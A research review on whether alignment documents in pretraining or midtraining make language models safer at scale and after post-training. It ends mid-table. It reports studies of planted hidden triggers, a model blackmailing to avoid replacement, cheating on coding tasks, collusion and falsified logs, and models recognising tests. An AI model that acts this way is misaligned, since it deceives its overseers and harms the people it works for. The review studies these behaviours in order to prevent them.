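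They tested the return, or rebound, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers.
2. Fine-tune the result on 100 to 2,000 bad examples, either negative reviews or unsafe answers.
3. Have another model score the output, and plot the score against the number of bad examples.

Models that had seen more good examples started with better scores but lost them faster, and then the decline slowed. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had a steeper initial drop and a flatter later decline. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern when pretraining increased from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens.

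By this measure, alignment from fine-tuning becomes more fragile as models grow and train for longer. But the curves don't show that pretraining pulls the model back. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they would pick up both the good and the bad behaviour faster even without such a pull. The later flattening may just mean that the score was near its floor. Three sizes are also too few to give a formula for how elasticity changes with model size, and Ji and colleagues leave quantifying this to future work.

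Their theory is relevant to alignment data in pretraining. It treats a model as a program with limited capacity that compresses several datasets at once. Training on new data worsens the model's fit to each old dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as the softer of two connected springs stretches further. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the fit to the alignment text worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text.

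Tice and colleagues' main runs had about 100 tokens of ordinary text for each token of alignment data. That is a far smaller imbalance than the one between trillions of pretraining tokens and a few thousand fine-tuning examples, so Ji and colleagues' theory implies that the effect of alignment data in pretraining should last longer than that of fine-tuning. It also implies that the effect of a fixed set of alignment data would become more fragile as the corpus grew, while that of a constant share would not. Ji and colleagues didn't test either implication, and their theorem has no term for the order of the data, so it treats early and late alignment data the same.

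### The effort needed to correct a finished model

Canale, an independent researcher, measured how the alignment burden, here the fine-tuning needed to reach a fixed safety target, changes with model size. The law to be fitted is

B = a × N^α

where B is the effort, N is the number of parameters and α is a separate exponent for each kind of risk. Canale compares B with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, correction takes up a shrinking part of the budget as models grow. If it is above 1, correction takes up a growing part.

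The main experiment used seven base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale froze each model and trained a small set of added parameters on corrective examples. Canale measured effort as the number of examples the model needed to meet the target at two successive checkpoints without losing more than 2 points on a general knowledge test. Measuring effort in compute instead of examples adds 1 to the exponent, because each example takes compute in proportion to model size.

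The target was a rate of 10% or less for false answers and 5% or less for stated dispositions, such as a wish for power or survival. The table gives the exponents in compute. The last column uses a curve whose exponent can change with size.

| Behaviour | All sizes | From 3 billion up | From 7 billion up | Estimate at 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.15 |
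| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

Over the whole range, larger models needed relatively few examples to correct. The fitted exponents imply that a model ten times larger needs about 9% as many examples for false answers and 30% as many for risky dispositions. Most of that advantage comes from the smaller sizes. At the top of the range the exponents approach 1, but the estimates are rough. At 72 billion parameters, the 95% interval is 0.04 to 2.34 for false answers and 0.63 to 1.33 for dispositions.

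The result for false answers also depends on the models' starting rates. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already close to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured the same way. For dispositions, the starting rate stayed between 37% and 48% at all sizes, and the exponent barely changed under this test.

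Sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a view the user has stated, shows that the size of a problem and the difficulty of correcting it can change separately. In the uncorrected models, agreement rose from 61% to 96% as model size increased. The exponent for correcting sycophancy was 0.83 after Canale added two more runs at 72 billion parameters, but this estimate is too uncertain to tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

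Canale also planted a hidden trigger in five instruction-tuned models of different sizes. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed it at every size. The number needed was nearly constant across sizes, like the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger. Safety training that didn't include the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes, even with 4,096 examples.

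Because these exponents measure fine-tuning effort, a developer can't use them to work out how many alignment documents to put in a corpus, or how far a 1% share would lower the misalignment rate. Fine-tuning also concentrates the corrective examples in a single run at the end of training, with no other data mixed in.

Differences between model families can be as large as those between sizes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of post-training, reports that presenting preference data in stages reduced harmful answers more in larger models, across three sizes of Qwen3. But on a bigger dataset, the same method lowered the rate of harmful answers by 35.3 points in Qwen3-8B and by only 6.6 points in LLaMA-3-8B, a model of about the same size. A forecast fitted to one family may therefore fail in another, even at the same size.

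### Why fits to small models underestimate later growth

The rising exponents have a possible mathematical explanation. Suppose that the total effort is the sum of two parts that grow at different rates:

B = a × N^p + c × N^q, with q larger than p

On logarithmic axes, the slope of B at any size is an average of p and q, weighted by each part's contribution to the total. If w is the second part's contribution, then

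slope = (1 − w) × p + w × q

The ratio of the second part to the first, (c/a) × N^(q − p), rises with N, so w moves towards 1 and the slope towards q. The slope increases at the rate w(1 − w)(q − p)² per unit of ln N, which is never negative. Canale proves that, for any number of parts, the slope increases at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. A straight line fitted to small models averages their lower slopes, so its forecast for any larger model is too low.

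The next table uses an invented example with p = 0.3 and q = 1.2. Size is relative to the smallest model. A developer fits a power law to the first two rows, gets an exponent of 0.53, and extrapolates.

| Relative size | First part | Second part | True total | Slope at this size | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.39 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 16 | 34 | 0.72 | 34 |
| 100 | 36 | 251 | 287 | 1.09 | 114 |
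| 1,000 | 71 | 3,981 | 4,053 | 1.18 | 386 |

At 100 times the smallest model size, correction takes 2.5 times the forecast effort, and at 1,000 times it takes more than 10 times the forecast. The relative effort of correction starts to rise somewhere between 10 and 100 times the smallest size, whereas the fitted exponent suggests that it keeps falling as models grow.

The argument holds only if the parts add up and keep following power laws. Canale notes that if some parts level off or disappear in larger models, a fit to small models can overestimate instead. The parts also may not add up, because training against false answers in the Qwen2.5 experiment also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average. Correcting both problems would therefore probably take less than the sum of what each takes alone. The slopes could also rise because Qwen2.5 models of different sizes were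 pretrained with different settings.

The same mathematics applies to a quantity that falls with size, such as the misalignment that remains after training on alignment data. Suppose, in another invented example, that the smallest model has a misalignment rate of 25%. Of this, 20 points shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of model size, and 5 points never change because the alignment documents don't cover some situations. A model ten times larger then has a rate of 11.3%. A power law through these two points predicts 5.1% at 100 times the smallest size and 2.3% at 1,000 times, but the true rates are 7% and 5.6%. In this example, the developer would overestimate how well alignment data works in large models.

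## Does the effect survive post-training?

The effect partly survives, and how much depends on what post-training contains. In the models of Tice and colleagues, about three fifths of the benefit remained after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. OpenAI trained a different model on documents from the same collection, then applied reinforcement learning. The documents still affected answers to similar questions, but made no consistent difference in chats or in agentic tasks, where a model works through several steps with tools.

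### How post-training narrows the gap

Post-training can reduce the benefit of alignment data in two ways. It may teach the comparison model the same behaviour, so the alignment data adds less, or it may undo what the alignment data taught.

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned every model on two passes through the same 2.15 million conversations, then on 270,000 preference pairs. About 7% of the conversations and 10% of the pairs concerned safety. The misalignment rate fell by about 10 percentage points in the model pretrained without alignment documents and rose by 4 points in the model that had seen them throughout pretraining, so the gap between the two shrank from 36 points to 22. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap was about 24 points.

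The researchers attribute the small rise to a mismatch in subject matter. Their alignment documents were about AIs that deceive or seek power, whereas the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests from users. Safety training may do little to maintain kinds of behaviour it doesn't cover.

A developer can't use a single correction for post-training, because the share of the benefit that survives depends on when the documents appear in training. Based on the published rates, 61% of the base-model benefit survived when the documents appeared throughout training, but only 28% when they appeared in midtraining alone.

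The model trained on misalignment documents throughout ended up less misaligned than the model without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as in the experiments on toxic text. But the same kind of document raised the rate of misalignment after post-training when it came late, so exposure alone can't explain the result.

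They also tested whether alignment documents prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more broadly. The documents didn't prevent it, although their effect survived further fine-tuning on harmless data.

### After reinforcement learning on reasoning

OpenAI began with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misalignment documents. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. They left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the documents' effect. The three models had similar general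 capabilities afterwards.

| Tests | What they cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Deception, power-seeking and similar scenarios | Best with alignment documents, worst with misalignment documents |
| Seven chat tests | Deception in real conversations, blackmail, compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and others | Both kinds of document did as well as no documents or better, and usually about equally well |
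| Agentic tests | Secret rule-breaking, and cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

Even on the two-choice questions, the differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often. They were smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

The chat results include two exceptions. The model trained on alignment documents did better on the blackmail test, but the model trained on misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, even without safety training, and this improvement was larger than the effect of the documents. Agentic results were just as mixed, with the alignment-document model doing best on tests of collusion and falsifying logs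 and worst on a test that involved checking long documents.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, so that it learned good behaviour from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. Comparing the results with those from unrelated documents would help to test this, because the improvement over the third model could also come from the additional training. The researchers add that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that other kinds of document or earlier placement might work better, and that the documents might make models better at recognising tests without making them behave better.

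### Why the null result can't be blamed on size

The two experiments differ in nearly everything except the source of the documents.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini, with no parameter count given |
| Alignment data | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | About 0.34 billion tokens |
| Placement | Mixed with ordinary text during or after pretraining | A separate stage after pretraining, with no other text |
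| Post-training | Supervised and preference training, with safety examples | Supervised training and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests, with reasoning before each answer |

Any one of the differences in the table could explain why the payoff was much smaller for the larger model. The change of test alone could explain much of the drop, since Tice and colleagues never ran chat or agentic tests of this kind, and their models were too weak for the agentic ones. The results on the shared questions are the most comparable, and there the expected order held. The payoff on those questions may have been smaller simply because the larger model already answered well and had less room to improve.

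Researchers would have to change one row at a time to find the cause. The most informative run would probably apply the other study's supervised and preference training to the OpenAI model, because this would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the model.

### Documents that explain a specification

Training on other documents has produced much larger improvements on agentic tests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, a text that describes how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that followed the specification. Example conversations are compatible with many principles, and the documents are meant to influence which principle the model infers.

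In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations to prefer cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

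The more realistic test put a model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that it was about to be replaced, and gave it a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations, so the test was very different from the training. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No specification training | 68% | 54% |
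| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach a given misalignment rate. But when Qwen3 was fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, the version without the documents eventually caught up, and both versions had misalignment rates close to zero. The benefit of the documents therefore shrank as fine-tuning increased, although a harder test might still have shown a difference. A developer who tests alignment documents with only a little fine-tuning could overestimate their benefit in a production model.

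The content of the specification also mattered. When one version gave five bare rules, some models reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. On Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with additional detailed rules and 2% with explanations of the values behind the rules. The amount of training data was the same in each case.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reproduced the cheese experiment with six open models and got much less consistent results. To separate the specific benefit of combining documents with fine-tuning from the separate effects of each, the researchers calculated

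interaction = T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly a model expresses the intended value. A positive result means that the combination does more than the two separate effects added together. Of twelve combinations of model and value, six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for pro-American values but not for affordability. The reproduction used one training run per condition, where the original used four, and had to reconstruct some of the materials.

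### When fine-tuning data points the other way

The same study tested alignment midtraining in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described clerks who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments where both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on assignments where the motives conflict.

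After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, made the choice that fit the charter 90% of the time. A control model trained on unrelated text made that choice 37% of the time, a gap of 53 points. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk chose profit over the charter, the rates fell to 13% and 5%, and the gap to 8 points.

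Only 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit, but the other 98% gave no information about the motive, so every example that distinguished between the charter and profit favoured profit. Most of the benefit of the documents still disappeared when 10% of the examples favoured the charter and another 10% favoured profit.

In ordinary conversation, the charter model with 2% conflicting examples knew, recited and endorsed the rules about as often as the model without such examples. But the two models' behavior differed by 77 percentage points, which a developer who tested only what they said about their values would have missed.

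Conflicting fine-tuning examples do not always erase the benefit of specification documents. When *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the company-email experiment on Qwen2.5, reversing 2% of the fine-tuning examples raised the misalignment rate from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them, so the documents' benefit shrank only from 38 percentage points to 34. At 20% reversed examples, the model with specification documents was as misaligned as one that had received no specification training.

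### Dose and model size after fine-tuning

The shipping experiment also covered several model sizes and amounts of data. The next table gives the benefit in percentage points after fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, calculated from the published rates. The models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters are from the Gemma 3 family. A dash means the researchers published no such comparison.

| Charter tokens | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion | About 110 billion |
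|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −1 | −3 | – | – |
| 5 million | 1 | 10 | 8 | – |
| 19 or 20 million | – | 31 | 14 | 31 |
| 50 million | 3 | 43 | 36 | – |
| 190 million | – | – | 32 | 53 |

More documents generally increased the benefit, except in the smallest model, which showed none at any dose. A developer who tested only that model would have predicted no benefit for larger models either. Between 12 and 27 billion parameters, the benefit at a given dose didn't grow.

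Small differences in the table mean little, because each cell compares one training run with another. The 27-billion-parameter control models were all trained on unrelated text, yet the rate at which they made the charter's choice ranged from 26% to 43%. The 20-million-token result for the largest model also comes from an earlier training recipe.

Most of the benefit came from documents with worked examples of clerks applying the rules. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens of documents without worked examples gave a benefit of only 15 points, compared with 43 for the usual mixture. Explaining a rule may therefore be a poor substitute for showing it in use, at least for arbitrary procedures like these.

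Another experiment used an invented programming language, "Python 4". Midtraining documents described eight of its rules, and fine-tuning then demonstrated only four. As the models practised those four, they mostly stopped using the others. When the amount of midtraining data grew with model size, models with 12, 31 and about 110 billion parameters used the undemonstrated rules 9%, 24% and 50% of the time after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples. When every model saw 40 million midtraining tokens, the figures were 8%, 26% and 10%. The largest model retained much more when it received more midtraining data, so a fixed number of documents may not be enough at every size.

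O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found a dose curve that fell and then rose again. They used documents to teach a model that bad behaviour belongs only in a special mode, marked by a new token. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice in that mode and tested it outside that mode. They wanted to stop the harmful behaviour from spreading while keeping useful lessons from the same data, such as answering in German.

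In a model with 120 billion parameters, this lowered the rate of harmful advice from 49% to 21%. The researchers then varied the amount of midtraining data from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The rate was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. They suspect that with too many documents, the examples of bad behaviour start to outweigh the condition attached to them.

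The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters were not consistently effective at 30 billion. At 550 billion, they reduced broader misalignment but had little effect on harmful advice. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so these results don't show that the method works best at that size. But a developer can't assume that the best dose for one model will be best for another. A simpler method, telling the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice, worked at least as well in most comparisons.

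### When the reward ignores the motive

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model which answers to give, while reinforcement learning rewards results and usually leaves the model's reasons open. The shipping study replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments, using a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. When the model did not write out its reasoning, the charter documents had an effect of only 8 points. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect was 34 points according to the paper's text, or about 20 according to its full results. When the model trained with reinforcement learning did write out its reasoning, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then chose the cheaper crew.

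Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* offer one explanation of how the starting point might matter. Suppose that a model chooses among strategies, each with an adjustable score that determines its probability. At every step, training changes the score of strategy k in proportion to

π_k × (r_k − r̄)

Here π_k is the probability of the strategy, r_k is its reward and r̄ is the current average reward. If two strategies earn the same high reward, the more probable one gets the larger increase, so the gap between their probabilities grows. Alignment data that made an honest motive slightly more probable at the start could therefore determine which motive the model ends up with.

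The outcome changes if cheating earns more. Suppose honest work solves 80% of tasks and cheating always earns full reward. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the changes follow from the formula.

| Strategy | Reward | Early probability | Early change | Late probability | Late change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 10% | +0.071 | 99% | −0.002 |
| Cheating | 1.0 | 1% | +0.009 | 1% | +0.002 |
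| Failing | 0 | 89% | −0.080 | 0% | 0 |

Honest work increases fastest at first because the model tries it more often. Once failures have disappeared, the average reward is just above 0.8, so training begins to favour cheating. In this toy model, with enough training, the model always ends up using the strategy that earns the most reward. A short test could therefore make temporary good behaviour look stable.

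The shipping result fits the version with equal rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the charter model already chose the cheaper crew slightly more often than the charter's choice (32% against 26%), and it still chose the cheaper crew more often afterward. One case can't confirm the theory, and Geodesic presents the toy models as illustrations, not as proof that language models behave this way.

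The effect of alignment documents can also survive reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. In a smaller, Haiku-class model, the advantage of the constitution documents persisted throughout reinforcement learning.

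Anthropic's reinforcement learning specifically rewarded harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents. OpenAI rewarded only correct answers to mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. This difference could explain why the two results differ, but so could the documents, since Anthropic's described the particular character the model was meant to adopt. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their method to prevent cheating in training environments that reward it. They also have no systematic evidence of how the method scales, although Anthropic has used it in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

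Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the original study of alignment pretraining, now describes the method as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under production post-training, and considers long reinforcement learning for capabilities a likely source of misalignment. Its researchers are moving away from full pretraining runs towards midtraining and early supervised fine-tuning. They want to find a starting point from which a model is less likely to discover bad strategies during reinforcement learning, and less likely to generalise from them if it does. Tests of this research plan were only beginning when Geodesic announced it.

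### What a small pipeline needs to include

A small pipeline can inform a forecast for a deployed model only if its post-training includes the same main components as the production run. It needs supervised fine-tuning and, if the production run uses them, preference training and safety examples in similar proportions. The developer should test several amounts of fine-tuning data, because the advantage of specification documents shrank as the amount grew. Some runs should also include a small, known share of examples that conflict with the alignment data, since real training data may contain such examples without the developer noticing.

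Reinforcement learning should include ordinary tasks with checkable answers and some tasks on which cheating earns a higher reward. If the production model will also be rewarded for harmlessness, the developer should compare runs with and without those rewards. The stage must be long enough to show whether the benefit of the earlier training changes. In the 2026 study *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a midtrained model kept its lead of about two points on a coding benchmark through 20 steps of reinforcement learning, but the researchers considered this too short to measure what reinforcement learning adds. The developer also needs several runs with different random seeds. In one set of experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, most of the methods that worked in some runs failed in at least one other.

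Testing the model trained with alignment data and a matched control after every post-training stage would show where the benefit disappears. The tests should cover the models' actions as well as their stated views.

Very small models can't complete this pipeline, because they are too weak for agentic tasks and may not respond to the documents at all. To study midtraining, a developer can instead save compute by starting from an existing large base model. The main midtraining run of O'Brien and colleagues used 600 million tokens, half of them ordinary text, on a model that activates about 12 billion parameters per token. By the usual estimate, that takes about 1/500 of the compute of one pretraining run by Tice and colleagues, not counting post-training. Studying alignment data spread throughout pretraining still requires training models from scratch.

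## Why do small runs mislead about larger models?

A small run can lead to a wrong prediction about a larger model even if its alignment data is above the threshold for learning and its post-training includes every production stage. Sometimes the training setup is the cause, for example when the learning rate suits one dataset better than another. Sometimes the test measures something different in a small model than in a large one. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary data and standard benchmarks, so its relevance to alignment data is partly inferred.

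### Learning rates that change the winner

Researchers who compare datasets with small models usually train every model with the same settings to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that this can make the worse dataset look better. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original corpus gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures when the rate was slightly higher.

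In production, developers tune the training settings to the dataset they have chosen, so Wang and colleagues asked which dataset does best with its own best settings. They compared 23 data recipes, which differed in their sources, filters or removal of duplicates. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters. The large models had 774 million and 1 billion, and for these they tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of the recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the 774-million-parameter model's ranking. A developer who considered only the small models' top few recipes could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

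A single training step shows how a ranking can flip. If η is the learning rate, the loss on the test text changes by about

−ηa + (η²/2)b

Here *a* measures how well the adjustment from the training data matches the one that would help on the test text. The curvature *b* measures how much a long step overshoots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dataset A has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 10, and dataset B has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 6. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0087. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, so B is now better.

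The remedy is to train the small models at a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. Wang and colleagues recommend 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which is 30 to 300 times lower than the standard rate for their 125-million-parameter model. Lowering the rate raised the rank correlation between that model and the tuned 1-billion-parameter model above 0.95. They also proved that training at a low rate preserves the order of datasets in wide random-feature models, which are simplified networks where only the output weights are trained.

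A direct measurement supports their explanation. They summed the first-order term over 2,000 steps of training the small model. This sum had a correlation of about 0.88 with the large model's ranking, even at learning rates where the small model's loss had a correlation below 0.4 with that ranking.

Wang and colleagues judged the recipes by loss and five standard benchmarks, so their remedy has not been tested on dispositions. A model trained at such a low learning rate learns little, and would probably score at chance on questions about high-stakes choices. Its loss mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text, so the method could favour alignment documents that merely share the test's wording. The method also ranks recipes without estimating how much each one helps.

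The remedy also works poorly for questions about timing, because a learning rate 30 times lower makes Bergsma and colleagues' retention timescale 30 times longer, which changes the best position for the data.

### Small models need more tuning

Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This implies that a developer who tries four random settings has a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. Too little tuning therefore makes small models look worse than they should and the improvement with size look too steep.

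Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law when they used only four training settings per model size. They found a rough one with 64 settings and an accurate one with 256. Most studies of alignment data have used one training run per condition, often with settings borrowed from ordinary pretraining. That may matter little when 1% of the text changes, but a final stage in which half the text is alignment data could need different settings.

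Even well-tuned small models support only limited extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to several independent sets of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Assumptions about that constant can also change which design looks better at larger scale. When the researchers compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, the design that did worse in the trained range was predicted to overtake the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if both shared the same one.

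### How often small runs choose the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often small runs correctly predict which of two corpora is better for training a larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora. In each pair, the correct choice was the corpus with the better average benchmark score across three 1-billion-parameter runs.

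Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better large model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small model took about 2% of the compute of a large one. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by a rule that ignored the corpus, which Wang and colleagues criticise for the reasons above. If the results follow a normal distribution, the two studies' figures are roughly comparable, with a rank correlation of 0.75 equivalent to choosing correctly in about 78% of pairs and 0.95 to about 90%.

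The 80% figure doesn't transfer directly to alignment data, because it describes choices between whole corpora, scored on benchmarks of general ability. Replacing one collection of alignment documents with another, when each makes up 1% of the training text, might hardly change a model's scores on those benchmarks but greatly change its behaviour.

The ranking of datasets may also change as models get larger. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues made 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering pages, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law to each version. Both the exponents and the coefficients differed between versions, so the curves could cross.

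In an invented example, the removable loss after training on D tokens is 400/D^0.30 for one dataset and 1,000/D^0.34 for another. At 1 billion tokens the losses are 0.80 and 0.87, so the first dataset is better. At 100 billion tokens they are 0.20 and 0.18, so the second is better.

Ardalani and colleagues found many such crossings, and the best mixture of rewritten and natural text also changed with compute. Filtering out offensive pages was one of the interventions that altered the exponents. Developers who filter or rewrite harmful pages are making the same kind of change, so their rankings from small runs could be just as likely to reverse at larger scales.

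But some of the points where the curves cross are forecasts. The published curves extend to 10²⁷ operations, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes about 10²². The fitted coefficients and exponents were also correlated, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. Raising both can leave a curve almost unchanged over the range of the data, so the individual exponents may be uncertain. Shukor and colleagues let the exponents vary with the mixture of sources and found no significant improvement in fit.

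Magnusson and colleagues also saw frequent crossings, though they had trouble telling them from noise. Their 80% success rate suggests that few rankings truly reverse between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, but it can't rule out reversals in much larger models.

### The luck of a single run

Two runs with the same data and settings can differ if they use different random seeds, because the seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. For some corpora, Magnusson and colleagues found a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds on most tasks at 1 billion parameters. If misalignment rates also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gap of less than about 5.5 points could be due to chance.

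Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that runs sometimes split into two groups, one that learns a skill and one that doesn't. They replaced the values in the last attention layer and output layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with random ones, then continued training it on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

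With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in every run with just 10% MMLU questions, but the researchers trained it for five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason.

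Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. In separate experiments with small models trained to add long numbers, average accuracy over hundreds of seeds rose fairly smoothly with model size, while the most common result jumped. A sudden improvement between single runs at two model sizes may therefore reflect a gradual rise in the chance of success.

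Suppose alignment documents lower the misalignment rate by 30 percentage points when a model learns from them and have no effect otherwise. If 30% of small models and 90% of large ones learn from them, the average reductions are 9 and 27 points. A developer who trained three small models would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no benefit in any of them.

### Heavily trained models respond differently

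Small test runs can predict a production model's pretraining loss even when the two differ in tokens per parameter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, found that raising the ratio of tokens to parameters shifted the curve of loss against compute but left its slope nearly unchanged. From runs that used 300 times less compute, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter.

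Dataset rankings were also fairly stable when Wang and colleagues varied their small runs from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. At low learning rates, the rank correlation with a 410-million-parameter model stayed above 0.85. However, they tested only 14 recipes and never repeated text, whereas developers often repeat alignment documents.

The bigger problem may come after pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining went from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on the same conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one at following instructions and 2% worse on science questions.

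The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have trained long enough for the decline to begin.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in length of pretraining. To remove this difference, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then disturbed the finished models by adding random noise or by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. The same disturbance worsened predictions of web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer.

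Post-training might therefore erase more of what a production model learned from alignment data than it would in a lightly trained small model. Ji and colleagues' results also suggest this, because TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining lost fine-tuned behaviour faster. However, Springer and colleagues measured general abilities, and what a model learns from alignment data spread through pretraining might last longer than other knowledge.

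### Models that can't take the test

Suppose that models guess between two actions whenever they don't understand a scenario, and that in the scenarios they do understand, alignment data always lowers the misalignment rate from 45% to 5%.

| Scenarios understood | Rate without alignment data | Rate with alignment data | Measured payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
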